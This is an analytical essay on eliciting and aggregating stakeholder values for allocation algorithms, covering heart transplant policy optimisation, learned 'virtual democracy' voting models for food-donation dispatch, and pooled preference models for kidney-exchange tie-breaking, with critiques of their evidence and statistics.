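Zilberstein and colleagues did this for adult heart transplants in the United States. The current policy places patients in six classes of medical urgency. These classes, combined with blood type and distance, produce 68 priority tiers, and waiting time determines the order within each tier. The researchers think that asking how much such attributes should count would confuse means with ends. That distinction comes from earlier work on kidney exchange by John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm, who also co-wrote the heart study.

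Suppose a type O heart arrives and two patients could use it, a slightly sicker one with type AB blood and one with type O. Shown only this pair, many people would choose the sicker patient. But the AB patient can accept a heart of any blood type, while the type O patient can accept only type O. A system that always followed this answer would leave type O patients waiting longer, and more of them might die. A participant who wanted to save as many people as possible would have given an answer that works against that aim.

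Stakeholders' answers about patients also leave little to optimise, because they prescribe the allocation rule that the optimiser is supposed to find. If stakeholders weight outcomes instead, the optimiser can still search for the rule, and the weights can be reused when medical practice or the supply of donors changes. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore did not limit their questions to outcomes that are achievable today.

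However, people have views about procedures that no average can express. For example, the lung score gives points to candidates who once donated an organ, because of what the system owes them, and nobody could convey that view by choosing between two sets of national statistics. A participant might also approve of a set of statistics but be appalled by the individual decisions needed to produce it.

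The researchers and their clinical advisers chose six outcomes. The table lists each outcome, its scale in the survey and the weights participants gave it.

| Outcome | Survey scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of listed patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
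| Patients transplanted within a year of listing | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Life years gained are the years a recipient is expected to live with the transplant minus the years expected without it. "Biologically disadvantaged" patients have type O blood or antibodies that rule out more than half of donors.

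The last outcome on the list, a short journey, fits poorly with the argument for asking about ends, because nobody values a short journey for its own sake. It costs less and is safer for the heart. If long journeys shorten recipients' lives, a good estimate of life years already includes that harm, and a separate weight on distance may count it twice.

### From forty answers to six weights

The elicitation program starts with every set of six non-negative weights that add up to 1, and discards the sets that conflict with a participant's answers. Suppose only two outcomes mattered, life years and waitlist survival, with weights w and 1 − w. The program might first offer 3.4 more life years per heart in exchange for waitlist survival 10 percentage points lower. Each change covers a fifth of its scale, so the exchange is an improvement only if w is above 0.5. A participant who accepts rules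 out lower values. The next offer might be 1.7 more life years for 15 points of survival, which is an improvement only if 0.1w is greater than 0.3(1 − w), or w is above 0.75. If the participant refuses, w lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the third question can test the middle of that range.

With six outcomes, the weights not yet ruled out fill a five-dimensional region. The program calculates a central point of this region and constructs two outcomes that would score the same if that point were the true weights. The two outcomes differ in the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. A preference for either one cuts the region near its middle, and an answer of "too close to call" leaves only a thin slice. A small margin for error keeps a slightly wrong answer from eliminating the true weights.

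This first phase shrinks the region quickly but can stall before the weights are precise, so after at most 30 questions the program switches to a second phase that is guaranteed to finish. If utility is linear and each outcome is a vector x of length 1, the score w·x is highest when x points in the same direction as the weights w. The second phase can therefore find the weights by finding the participant's favourite outcome.

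The program lays out a grid of millions of hypothetical outcomes and removes those that the first phase has already ruled out. It then draws a random sample of the rest and uses the participant's comparisons to sort them. Every outcome that must lose to the current favourite, given all the answers so far, drops out. In the basic version of the method, a round eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates on average. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

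d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

plus the questions from the first phase, where d is the number of outcomes and ε the permitted error. They set ε at 0.05.

The proof assumes that people answer without mistakes. In simulations with random mistakes, the two-phase method's final error was 30% lower than that of Ge and colleagues' method, which needs about the same number of questions. This is a good reason to prefer the two-phase method for human participants.

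The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. Another 22 people gave up after about eight questions on average. The researchers therefore excluded nearly half of those who started, who may well include the people who found six-way trade-offs hardest to think about.

On the ten follow-up questions, the accuracy of the fitted functions rises from 75.8% to 80.0% without the replies of "too close to call". The researchers also report 93.6% when they ignore errors where the two options' scores differ by at most 0.1. I would not rely on that figure, because a tolerance of 0.1 is very generous when the final policy beats the current one by only 0.13 on the same kind of scale.

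A linear function might miss thresholds or absolute priorities that people would mention if asked, so the researchers compared it with three language models that were given participants' explanations. The linear function predicted 82.3% of the follow-up answers. The language models predicted between 64.6% and 73.1% when given only the answers and explanations. The best result with a language model was 79.2%, when the model also received the fitted weights as a guide. Using a language model only when the linear function scored the options close together did no better. The linear function's lead was four answers out of 130, and two of the three language models were small, so the test does not show that linear functions are superior.

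### Averaging the weights

Because the functions are linear, averaging them is the same as averaging their weights. For m participants with weights w₁ to wₘ,

(1/m)(w₁·x + w₂·x + … + wₘ·x) = w̄·x

where w̄ is the mean of the weights. The optimiser needs only this one set of numbers, and if every participant's weights are accurate to within 0.05, so is the mean. It does require putting everyone's weights on a common scale first, which is the choice that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

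The mean weights are easier to judge in natural units. One more life year per heart is worth about as much as 4 percentage points of waitlist survival, or 15 points on the transplant rate of disadvantaged communities. It is also worth about 540 extra miles of travel. (The weight of 0.28 on waitlist survival applies to the whole distance from 50% to 100%.)

Participants disagreed a good deal about the weights. For biologically disadvantaged patients, the standard deviation (0.16) is larger than the mean (0.10). Since weights cannot be negative, this suggests that a few people gave these patients a lot of weight and most gave them little. Those few raise the average, so it may not match anyone's actual view.

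Zilberstein and colleagues describe the averaged function as utilitarian social welfare, but it is only loosely related to the welfare in Harsanyi's theorem. Participants never chose between gambles, so nobody knows whether they would be indifferent between, for example, a certain 10 life years per heart and an even chance of 5 or 15. Their utilities also represent their opinions about a transplant system, not how well their own lives are going. A patient waiting for a heart counts in the average only as far as the 26 participants care about such patients.

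All of those participants belonged to academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. Fifteen lived in the Northeast of the United States and one in the South. The paper compares the sample size to the number of large American transplant centres, but the participants did not represent those centres, so the comparison gives no reason to trust the weights, which are best read as a demonstration.

### Does the optimised policy do better?

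The last step turned the averaged function into a rule for offering hearts. For January to March 2019, a solver given data on every later donor and patient computed the best possible allocation. A neural network then learned to imitate those choices using only what is known when a heart arrives. The resulting policy ranks patients by their predicted life years gained plus a learned correction, which accounts for the other outcomes and for the value of keeping a patient available for a later heart. The researchers tested the policy in a simulator on the real sequence of events from April to December 2019. They compared it with current policy, with a rule that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and with the best allocation possible in hindsight.

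| | Current policy | Life years only | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waitlist survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplanted within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
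| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score on the averaged function | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight score | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The headline result is 95% against 66%. But a rule that considers only one of the six outcomes and needs no survey reaches 92%. By my calculation from the mean weights and the survey scales, life years account for about nine-tenths of the optimised policy's gain over current policy.

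The percentages also depend on where the scales start. Every policy keeps about 87% of waiting patients alive, and since that scale starts at 50%, this alone gives each policy about 0.21 points and pushes all the ratios towards 100%. A more informative measure is the share of the possible improvement over current policy that each rule achieves. Perfect hindsight scores 0.158 points more than current policy. The optimised policy achieves 84% of that gain and the life-years rule 77%.

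Waitlist survival was the participants' second priority, but it differs by at most 0.3 percentage points between the simulated policies. In the survey, participants had to consider trading away tens of points. Current policy's 4.53 life years also fall just below the bottom of the survey's scale. Because the survey used hypothetical outcomes, the weights may be reusable, but participants spent part of their effort on trade-offs that the system does not face.

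The survey did change who gets the hearts. Compared with the life-years rule, the optimised policy gains 0.11 fewer life years per heart but raises the transplant rate in disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%. It also raises the rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, whom the life-years rule leaves worse off than they are now. This seems a good trade, and almost everyone in the survey could accept it without agreeing with the average weights. A participant would prefer the life-years rule only if they weighted life years roughly fourteen times as heavily as disadvantaged communities and gave almost no weight to the biologically disadvantaged, and would prefer current policy only if they put more than two and a half times as much weight on distance as on life years. The ranking of these three policies thus depends much less on the exact weights than on which outcomes were included.

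Both scores are measured against the averaged function, so they don't show whether the values are right. The 95% measures how well the optimiser maximised the function it was given, and the 66% measures current policy against an objective that its designers never adopted. If the participants had cared only about short journeys, a good optimiser could have scored well on that too.

The true gain in life years is probably smaller than the jump from 4.5 to 10, though the jump is large enough that much of it may be real. The figures are predictions from statistical survival models, and the policies also choose patients by predicted life years. If the models overestimate the benefit for some kind of patient, a policy that favours high predictions will select more of those patients, and the simulator will count the overestimate as part of the gain.

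Hearts would also travel 121 miles further on average, a fifth more than now. They last less than about four hours outside the body, so the extra distance adds medical risk as well as expense. Participants gave distance little weight, and academics may not know how much it matters to surgeons. The hindsight allocation averages only 322 miles with almost the same life years, which suggests the long journeys come less from the participants' values than from not knowing which donors and patients will appear next.

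Finally, the simulator replays patients from 2019, whose doctors were responding to that year's rules. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by the same team, warns that models trained on past data may fail when hospitals adapt to a new policy. When the 2018 heart rules gave higher priority to patients supported by a balloon pump in the aorta, the share of patients with such a pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. A policy that ranks patients by predicted life years would give hospitals a reason to present their patients in ways that raise the prediction, and a simulation of 2019 cannot show to what extent they would do so.

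## Let a learned model of each stakeholder vote

A designer who averages people's weights must first put them on a common scale, and the choice of scale alone can decide which of two charities gets the food. Voting avoids this problem because a ballot records only how someone ranks the options.

People can't vote on every delivery, though. On a busy day, each dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue has to place more than 100 donations. In virtual democracy, a program learns a model of each participant from their answers to sample questions, predicts how that person would rank the options in each new case, and counts the predictions as votes. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) treat this as a substitute for the ideal but impractical process of having the people themselves vote on each decision.

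### The case for virtual democracy

Learned models save stakeholders a lot of effort. 412 Food Rescue placed about 1,760 donations in five months of 2018. If 23 people had voted on each one, they would have filled in some 40,000 ballots, with up to 380 charities on each. With the models, each person spends only a few hours at the start.

Each participant's model also stays separate, so a dispatcher can see that the volunteers ranked a charity third and the donors ranked it fortieth, and a participant who changes their mind can retrain one model without touching the others. The program has to run every model for every decision, but the food-donation program needed only about five seconds per donation. A self-driving car in an emergency doesn't have time for that, so Noothigattu and colleagues merged their voters' models into one.

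Voting only partly avoids the need for a common scale. The food project used the Borda count, in which a voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Each step down the list therefore lowers an option's score by one point, for every voter and at every position. Someone who thinks the top two charities are equally good and the third is hopeless cannot express that. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no voting rule is free of such defects. The Borda count replaces a difficult comparison of utilities with a convention that is easy to state and treats voters alike.

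Other researchers have used learned voters to stand in for people who don't turn up. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), a program infers absent voters' weights from the options they previously approved and fills in their missing votes.

### How 23 people built their models

412 Food Rescue wanted an algorithm because its dispatchers had too much to do and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, often because they were convenient choices. Lee and colleagues worked with the charity for a year and recruited three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Fifteen of the 23 participants completed every session.

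The researchers used earlier interviews to choose the factors a model could use. These were travel time, poverty, income, access to food, the number of clients a charity serves, the weeks since its last donation, its total donations over three months, and whether the food was a common type. The researchers left out the charities' addresses and types because these could suggest the clients' race, gender or age and invite biased answers.

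In the first session, each participant compared 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of charities and explained their choices aloud. A program fitted a linear utility function to the answers, using the normal-curve version of the random utility model. In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving scores to each factor, tried them on a few pairs and adjusted them. Writing rules made some people reconsider. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

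Finally, participants saw graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, along with the cases in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model over their own rules. Across the 14 people with results on 50 new comparisons, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of answers, compared with 78% for the hand-written rules.

This is decent evidence that people can recognise themselves in a fitted model, but it doesn't show that learning from comparisons is the better method. Many participants had built the learned model last, so it matched their current thinking. One recipient's representative chose the hand-written rules even though they predicted only 76% of his answers, against 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member's rules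 favoured poor areas, but her comparisons favoured short journeys because making them led her to think of daily operations. She chose the learned model, but someone else could reasonably have regarded the rules as her considered view.

### From models to recommendations

When a donation arrives, each participant's model scores and ranks the eligible charities. The Borda count then combines the rankings by awarding points for each position. Suppose one voter ranks three charities a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Charity a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3, and c gets 0 + 1 = 1. Charity b wins because neither voter ranks it last.

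The project gave some voters more weight than others. All but one of the participants who discussed this thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and Lee and colleagues averaged the shares participants proposed. The last column shows each group's share divided evenly among its members.

| Group | Share of the vote | Participants | Votes per participant, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
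| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people gave the staff the most weight, because the staff know the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last, because their part ends once the food leaves their doors. One staff member therefore counts for about as much as eight donors. If the first voter in the example is on the staff and the second is a donor, charity a wins with 30.7 points to b's 19.0. With shares this unequal, the three staff models have a great deal of control over the list, so calling the result a collective decision needs some qualification.

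The people who eat the food had no models, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the questions concerned how the service operates, and that clients usually don't know where a pantry's food comes from, so they lack the experience to judge the effects on other groups. The nonprofit also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons. The contact problem was real, but the argument from experience is weaker, because several of the factors concern need, which clients know a good deal about. Kahng (2021), in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, says that including clients in future work would be valuable.

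The program shows a dispatcher the top twelve charities, with each one's Borda score, its average rank in each stakeholder group and the factors on which it stands out. The dispatcher makes the final choice. Often none of the twelve was any group's first choice, because under the Borda count a charity that every group ranks fairly high can beat each group's favourite. Seven participants asked to see the groups' first choices too.

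Participants generally said that the process was fair and that they trusted the algorithm, though one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that the volunteers' models were much more varied. Kahng adds that the staff's approval may reflect a well-designed interface rather than the Borda count.

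### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the 23 models on the 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared the results with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini index of donations per organisation | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the bottom half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to a single organisation | 59 | 20 |
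| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. Choosing an eligible charity at random gave 32. The models spread donations much more evenly than the dispatchers had, while also favouring poorer areas. The nonprofit had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but on these data the models shortened the typical journey by about a tenth.

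However, the test compared the system only with the dispatchers and random choice, so it doesn't show that *voting* produced the gain. The models took into account how many weeks each charity had gone without a donation, and the staff's models weighted that heavily. Almost any formula that does so will spread donations around. A better test would have run the same donations through a single staff member's model, the average of all the weights, or a simple rule such as "the nearest charity that has received nothing for a month". If one of those had also reached a Gini index of about 42, voting would have done little to improve the distribution, though it might still have affected people's trust.

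A later study by Baharav and colleagues gives some reason to expect that result. It compared five ways of combining preferences on three datasets, including the food-donation one, and measured how often the collective ranking agreed with each voter's own. In the original data, the voters were so alike that the Borda count and the average of the weights both did well. This agreement does not measure how evenly donations would spread, but two rules that agree closely with the same similar voters will usually agree with each other.

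The comparison with dispatchers was also somewhat unfair to them. The program excluded charities that could not take the type of food or were not open for at least two hours between the donation's arrival and 6 pm. But in the simulation, nobody had to reach a charity by phone, and charities could not turn a donation down. Some of the dispatchers' repeated choices were probably charities that reliably said yes, so part of the improvement might disappear in practice.

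### Was the system used afterwards?

The 2019 study ends with a plan to deploy the system in the field, and Kahng still described deployment as the next step two years later. The researchers had built the interface into the nonprofit's existing software, but participants in the study tried it on a researcher's laptop.

412 Food Rescue now uses a recommendation tool, but apparently a much simpler one. In July 2024, Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* described "Suggested Nonprofits", a feature of the software platform that 412 Food Rescue shares with similar organisations. The tool removes charities that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are near the donor or have waited a long time for a donation. The article credits research done with Min Kyung Lee, the 2019 study's first author, and Jonathan Lynn. It doesn't mention voting or models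 of individual stakeholders.

The two ranking factors are also the two that the nonprofit's staff weighted most heavily in 2019. Donors, volunteers and recipient organisations had tended to give roughly equal importance to poverty, access to food and every other factor except size. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include food insecurity, but the data did not cover all the areas its partners serve. The tool in use is therefore closer to the staff's models than to the other groups'. That may be a sensible compromise for software that serves many cities, but the participation of the other 20 people had little visible effect on the formula.

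Ridge, who works for the platform, reports in *People Over Algorithms* that the number of donations to sites that had been in the lowest quarter has doubled since the tool's launch. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because some charities with unusually few donations in one period will receive more in the next whatever the software does. Ridge also argues that local knowledge beats any algorithm, since a dispatcher may know that a shelter is full because of the rain.

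In a spring 2026 lecture in *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026) still presented the food-donation case through the 2019 results on historical data. Procaccia co-wrote the original study and would probably have mentioned a live trial if there had been one. The learned models therefore seem never to have regularly allocated real donations, so the evidence that they would do it well still comes from simulation.

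### How wrong predictions enter the vote

If the models get 83% of comparisons right, they get about one in six wrong, so the program counts ballots that differ from the ones people would have cast. Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules are likely to produce the same result from the predicted rankings as from the true ones.

To answer this, they need an account of how predictions go wrong. They use a model that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. It starts from a true ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs of options they put in the wrong order. If d is the number of such pairs, then

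P(ranking) = φᵈ / Z

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When φ is close to 0, predictions are almost always perfect. When φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely and the predictions are worthless. Researchers usually apply this model to a group of people who are all trying to perceive one correct ranking. Here each person has their own true ranking, and the errors belong to the program.

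Suppose someone's true ranking of three charities is A, B, C, and φ is 0.5:

| Predicted ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% |

The rows in which B comes before A add up to a one-in-three chance that the program swaps these neighbours. The chance that it puts C before A is lower, at 24%, because A and C are further apart in the true ranking. With longer lists and smaller values of φ, the difference becomes much larger.

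φ has to be estimated from the measured accuracy of the predictions, which Kahng and colleagues put at about 90% for the food project, higher than the 83% that the learned models averaged in the published test. If 90% were the accuracy for neighbouring options, φ would be 1/9, and the model would practically never confuse options 30 places apart. The researchers considered that too optimistic, so they assume instead that the measured accuracy applies to comparisons between the options ranked first and κth, and prove their result for any κ. If κ is 10, φ is about 0.715, and the predictions put neighbouring charities in the wrong order 42% of the time.

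### Why the Borda count tolerates errors

Suppose 15 of 23 people truly rank the charities A, B, C and the other eight rank them B, A, C. The true Borda scores are 38 for A, 31 for B and 0 for C. With φ at 0.5, the predicted scores average 29.4, 26.4 and 13.1. Prediction errors bring the average scores closer together but don't change their order.

A single set of predictions can still rank the charities differently. In this example, B overtakes A about three times in ten, while C overtakes A only about three times in a thousand. C would overtake A only if errors in many models favoured it at once, and errors that favour A would cancel some of these.

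The theorem turns this into a guarantee for large groups. Take any accuracy above 50% and any small number ε. If one option's Borda score *per voter* exceeds another's by a large enough margin, the chance that the predictions preserve their order is at least

1 − εⁿ

where n is the number of voters. The required margin grows only slightly faster than κ and does not depend on the number of voters. The proof first shows that a prediction is very unlikely to move an option far from its true place: the chance that it falls by s places or more is at most φˢ/(1 − φ). It then adds up all the ways in which many small displacements could together close the gap between two options. With each additional voter, such a coincidence becomes less likely.

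The proof also gives an explicit bound that can be applied to a project of this size. With 23 equally weighted voters and φ at 0.715, a margin of 40 points per voter keeps the chance of a swap below one in a million. This margin means that voters place one charity 40 places above the other on average, about a tenth of a list of 380. At 36 points, the bound guarantees only that the chance is below about 18%. The twelve charities on the dispatcher's screen are probably closer together than that. The theorem therefore gives good protection against a charity jumping to the top when people rank it near the bottom, but guarantees little about the order within the top twelve. Preventing jumps from the bottom matters more, because the dispatcher chooses among the top twelve anyway.

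Real swap rates should be lower than this cautious bound. Kahng and colleagues simulated 100 voters ranking 40 options. When the voters' true rankings clustered around a single order, there were no swaps for φ up to 0.3. At higher values of φ, swaps quickly became rarer as the gap in scores grew.

### Why majority rules can fail

Many well-known voting rules put A first, B second and C third whenever majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Kahng and colleagues prove that every rule with this property can fail badly with predicted votes, even when the true majorities are large and the predictions are fairly good.

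In their counterexample, 550 people rank three charities S, A, B and 450 people rank them A, B, S. On the true rankings, S beats each of the others by 550 votes to 450, so a majority rule puts S first. A program then predicts the rankings with φ at 0.5. In the first group, S and A are adjacent, so a third of the models swap them and only about 367 still rank S above A. In the second group, S is two places below A, so only 24% of the models, or about 107, wrongly rank S above A. The expected total for S against A is therefore 474 votes out of 1,000, and A wins.

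Random variation rarely lets S win, and the predicted majority favours A about 96% of the time. With more voters, this wrong result becomes almost certain because the two groups' errors don't cancel. Supporters of S place it just above A and opponents place it far below, so errors switch more votes from S to A than from A to S.

With the Borda count, the true scores in this example are 1,450 for A, 1,100 for S and 450 for B. The predicted scores average 1,193, 1,043 and 764. The order is the same, and the chance that S and A swap is about one in 10,000.

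But the Borda count put A first from the start, although 55% of the people consider S the best charity. The theorem compares each rule's result on the predictions with the same rule's result on the true rankings. It shows that the Borda count is robust to prediction errors, but not whether its result is right. Someone who thinks the majority's favourite should win would consider A the wrong result, however stable it is. Kahng and colleagues note that their two results are not directly comparable, since the rules measure the gap between options differently. They also expect the positive result to extend to other rules that award points by position, so robustness is not a reason to prefer the Borda count to those.

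### When the errors are systematic

The guarantee assumes that each person's true ranking is the most likely prediction, that every model is equally accurate, and that the models' errors are independent of each other. Averaging over many voters helps only because the errors are independent. If all the models make the same mistake, adding voters makes the wrong result more stable.

In a likely example from the food project, several participants preferred medium-sized charities because a delivery, one carload of about 60 meals, suits them best. A linear function cannot represent this preference. It can favour large charities or small ones, but it always ranks medium-sized ones between them.

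Suppose three charities differ only in size, with 20, 200 and 800 clients, and all 23 participants put the medium-sized one first. Their own rankings would give it 46 Borda points. If 12 of the fitted models rank larger charities higher and 11 rank smaller ones higher, the large charity gets 24 points, the medium-sized one 23 and the small one 22. The food then goes to a charity that nobody put first, and surveying 2,300 people instead of 23 would not help.

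Kahng reports that the team tried polynomial functions, decision trees and neural networks, but linear models predicted best because there were so few answers to learn from. Linear models were therefore a reasonable choice for average accuracy, but they left this error in place. The hand-written rules could have avoided it, since participants could give medium-sized charities the highest score.

Accuracy also varied between groups. In the published test, the learned models predicted 92% of two staff members' answers but averaged only 77% for five volunteers. All three people whose hand-written rules did better than their learned models were volunteers. Even random errors reduce a group's influence. A perfect model always gives a person's first choice one point more than their second, whereas a model with φ at 0.5 gives it only 0.43 points more on average. The volunteers' official share of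 19% may overstate their real influence if many of them used the learned models. The samples are tiny, but any larger project could easily check whether accuracy differs between groups.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which builds on work by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, uses language models to predict which of two policy proposals a citizen would choose. The predictions tended to be more accurate than guesses based on citizens' political orientation. Adding them to a random sample gave better estimates of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone.

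Good average accuracy can hide a distorted result. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, study online consultations where nobody has time to vote on every proposal, so a program predicts the missing votes. In their example, 75% of the test predictions are correct, yet one proposal's approval falls from 80% to 40%. This can happen if the program gets the votes of half of that proposal's supporters wrong but predicts votes on the other proposals well. Using data from four consultations, with about 90,000 participants and a million votes, they found that models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion.

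A project like the one in Pittsburgh could test for this. Its 50 fresh comparisons per person tested each model separately, so they could not show whether the errors added up. If participants also ranked the same few charities for a sample of real donations, the organisers could run the Borda count on both the actual and the predicted ballots and see how often the food would have gone to a different charity.

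## Learn one model of society's values

Building a separate model of each participant takes many answers. Thirteen people in the food project made at least 90 comparisons each, and the learned models still mispredicted about one comparison in six. A pooled model needs far fewer answers from each person because it fits one set of scores to everyone's answers, so even someone who answers a single question contributes. The finished formula runs fast, and a public body can publish it so that a patient or a journalist can recalculate any decision.

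An early example is a 2018 system for self-driving cars, in which Noothigattu and colleagues merged models of individual voters into one. They used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that collects people's choices in imagined crashes.

### A kidney survey that only breaks ties

Some patients who need a kidney know someone willing to give one, but the two are medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs swap donors, so each patient gets a kidney from the other's donor. An algorithm looks for the plan with the most transplants, and several plans often tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, and two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so one of the type B patients has to wait. We can't choose which one by counting transplants, because either swap results in two.

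In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked online workers which patients to prefer. They first asked 100 people an open question about which attributes an allocation policy should and should not consider. Eighty people said it should consider age and ten said it should not, though the instructions had used age as an example. Habits that affect health (53 against 5) and general health (44 against 9) came next. Having dependants was a distant fourth, and the researchers dropped it.

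The researchers then gave each of the three attributes two values, which made eight imaginary patients. Another 289 workers chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs, which took them seven minutes on average. The researchers used the 8,092 answers to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each patient.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other illness | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
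| 30 | Rare | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

These scores are the exponentials of the utilities in the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, so the chance that a respondent chooses one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. For the top two patients, that is 1/1.236, or 81%. This probability doesn't measure relative importance, and respondents never compared two patients of one kind with three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program finds the largest possible number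 of transplants, then picks the plan with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. The rate was about the same for all eight types without the scores, but when the scores were used to break ties, patients of the top type found a match nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom type. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

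The sizes of the scores hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, keeping the same order, the program matched nearly the same proportions of each type.

Publishing the scores makes them easier to check. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which each drawback (age, drinking or cancer) multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The young heavy drinker with cancer should then score 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038, the product of the scores of the two young patients with one drawback each. In the published table, that patient has 0.089, and 0.038 appears beside the 70-year-old with no other drawback. This column seems to be in order of the patients' ID numbers, while everything else is in order of rank. Once the column is reordered, both versions rank the eight patients identically. The error didn't affect the simulations, which used the other version,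 but an outsider could not have found it if the models had been unpublished.

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and don't recommend using these weights, which are based on online workers' answers about only three attributes. The question format is also a problem, because someone who thinks age should play no part still had to choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who were otherwise the same, and the model treated the answer as a view about age.

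### Sampling values instead of averaging them

A single ranking always puts the young light drinker above the young heavy drinker, although some respondents chose the other way. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, therefore fitted a distribution of weights to the same answers. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive a kidney from the pair's donor. An unusual view of who should come first then has influence roughly in proportion to how common it is.

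In the median simulated run, the average recipient ranked 3.24 out of 8 under the weights drawn for that donor. The average rank was 3.66 when one fixed set of scores broke the ties and 4.06 when the program ignored the patients' attributes. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. With drawn weights, the match rates for the eight patient types fell between those of the other two methods, so the most popular patients lost part of the advantage they had under fixed scores.

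The better average rank is weak evidence, because the program used the same draws to choose the matches and to score them. A fairer test would have used the rankings of real respondents left out of the fit. Sampling also makes a decision harder to explain. A patient who loses a tie can inspect the distribution, but they lost partly because the program happened to draw a set of values unfavourable to them. Someone who thinks a fair lottery is the best way to settle equal claims may not mind this, though a lottery with equal chances for every patient would be simpler.

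### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

Earlier, a designer chose the Borda count to combine separate models. A pooled model applies nearly the same rule without anyone choosing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when people differ for reasons missing from the data, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled answers ranks the options by Borda count. Here an option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other options.

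The fitting procedure explains why. The best-fitting scores are those for which every option's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. If s(a) is the score of option a, and every pair comes up equally often, then

sum over b of P(a beats b) = sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b))))

The left side is the Borda count, up to a constant. The right side rises with s(a), so an option that wins more often must get a higher score.

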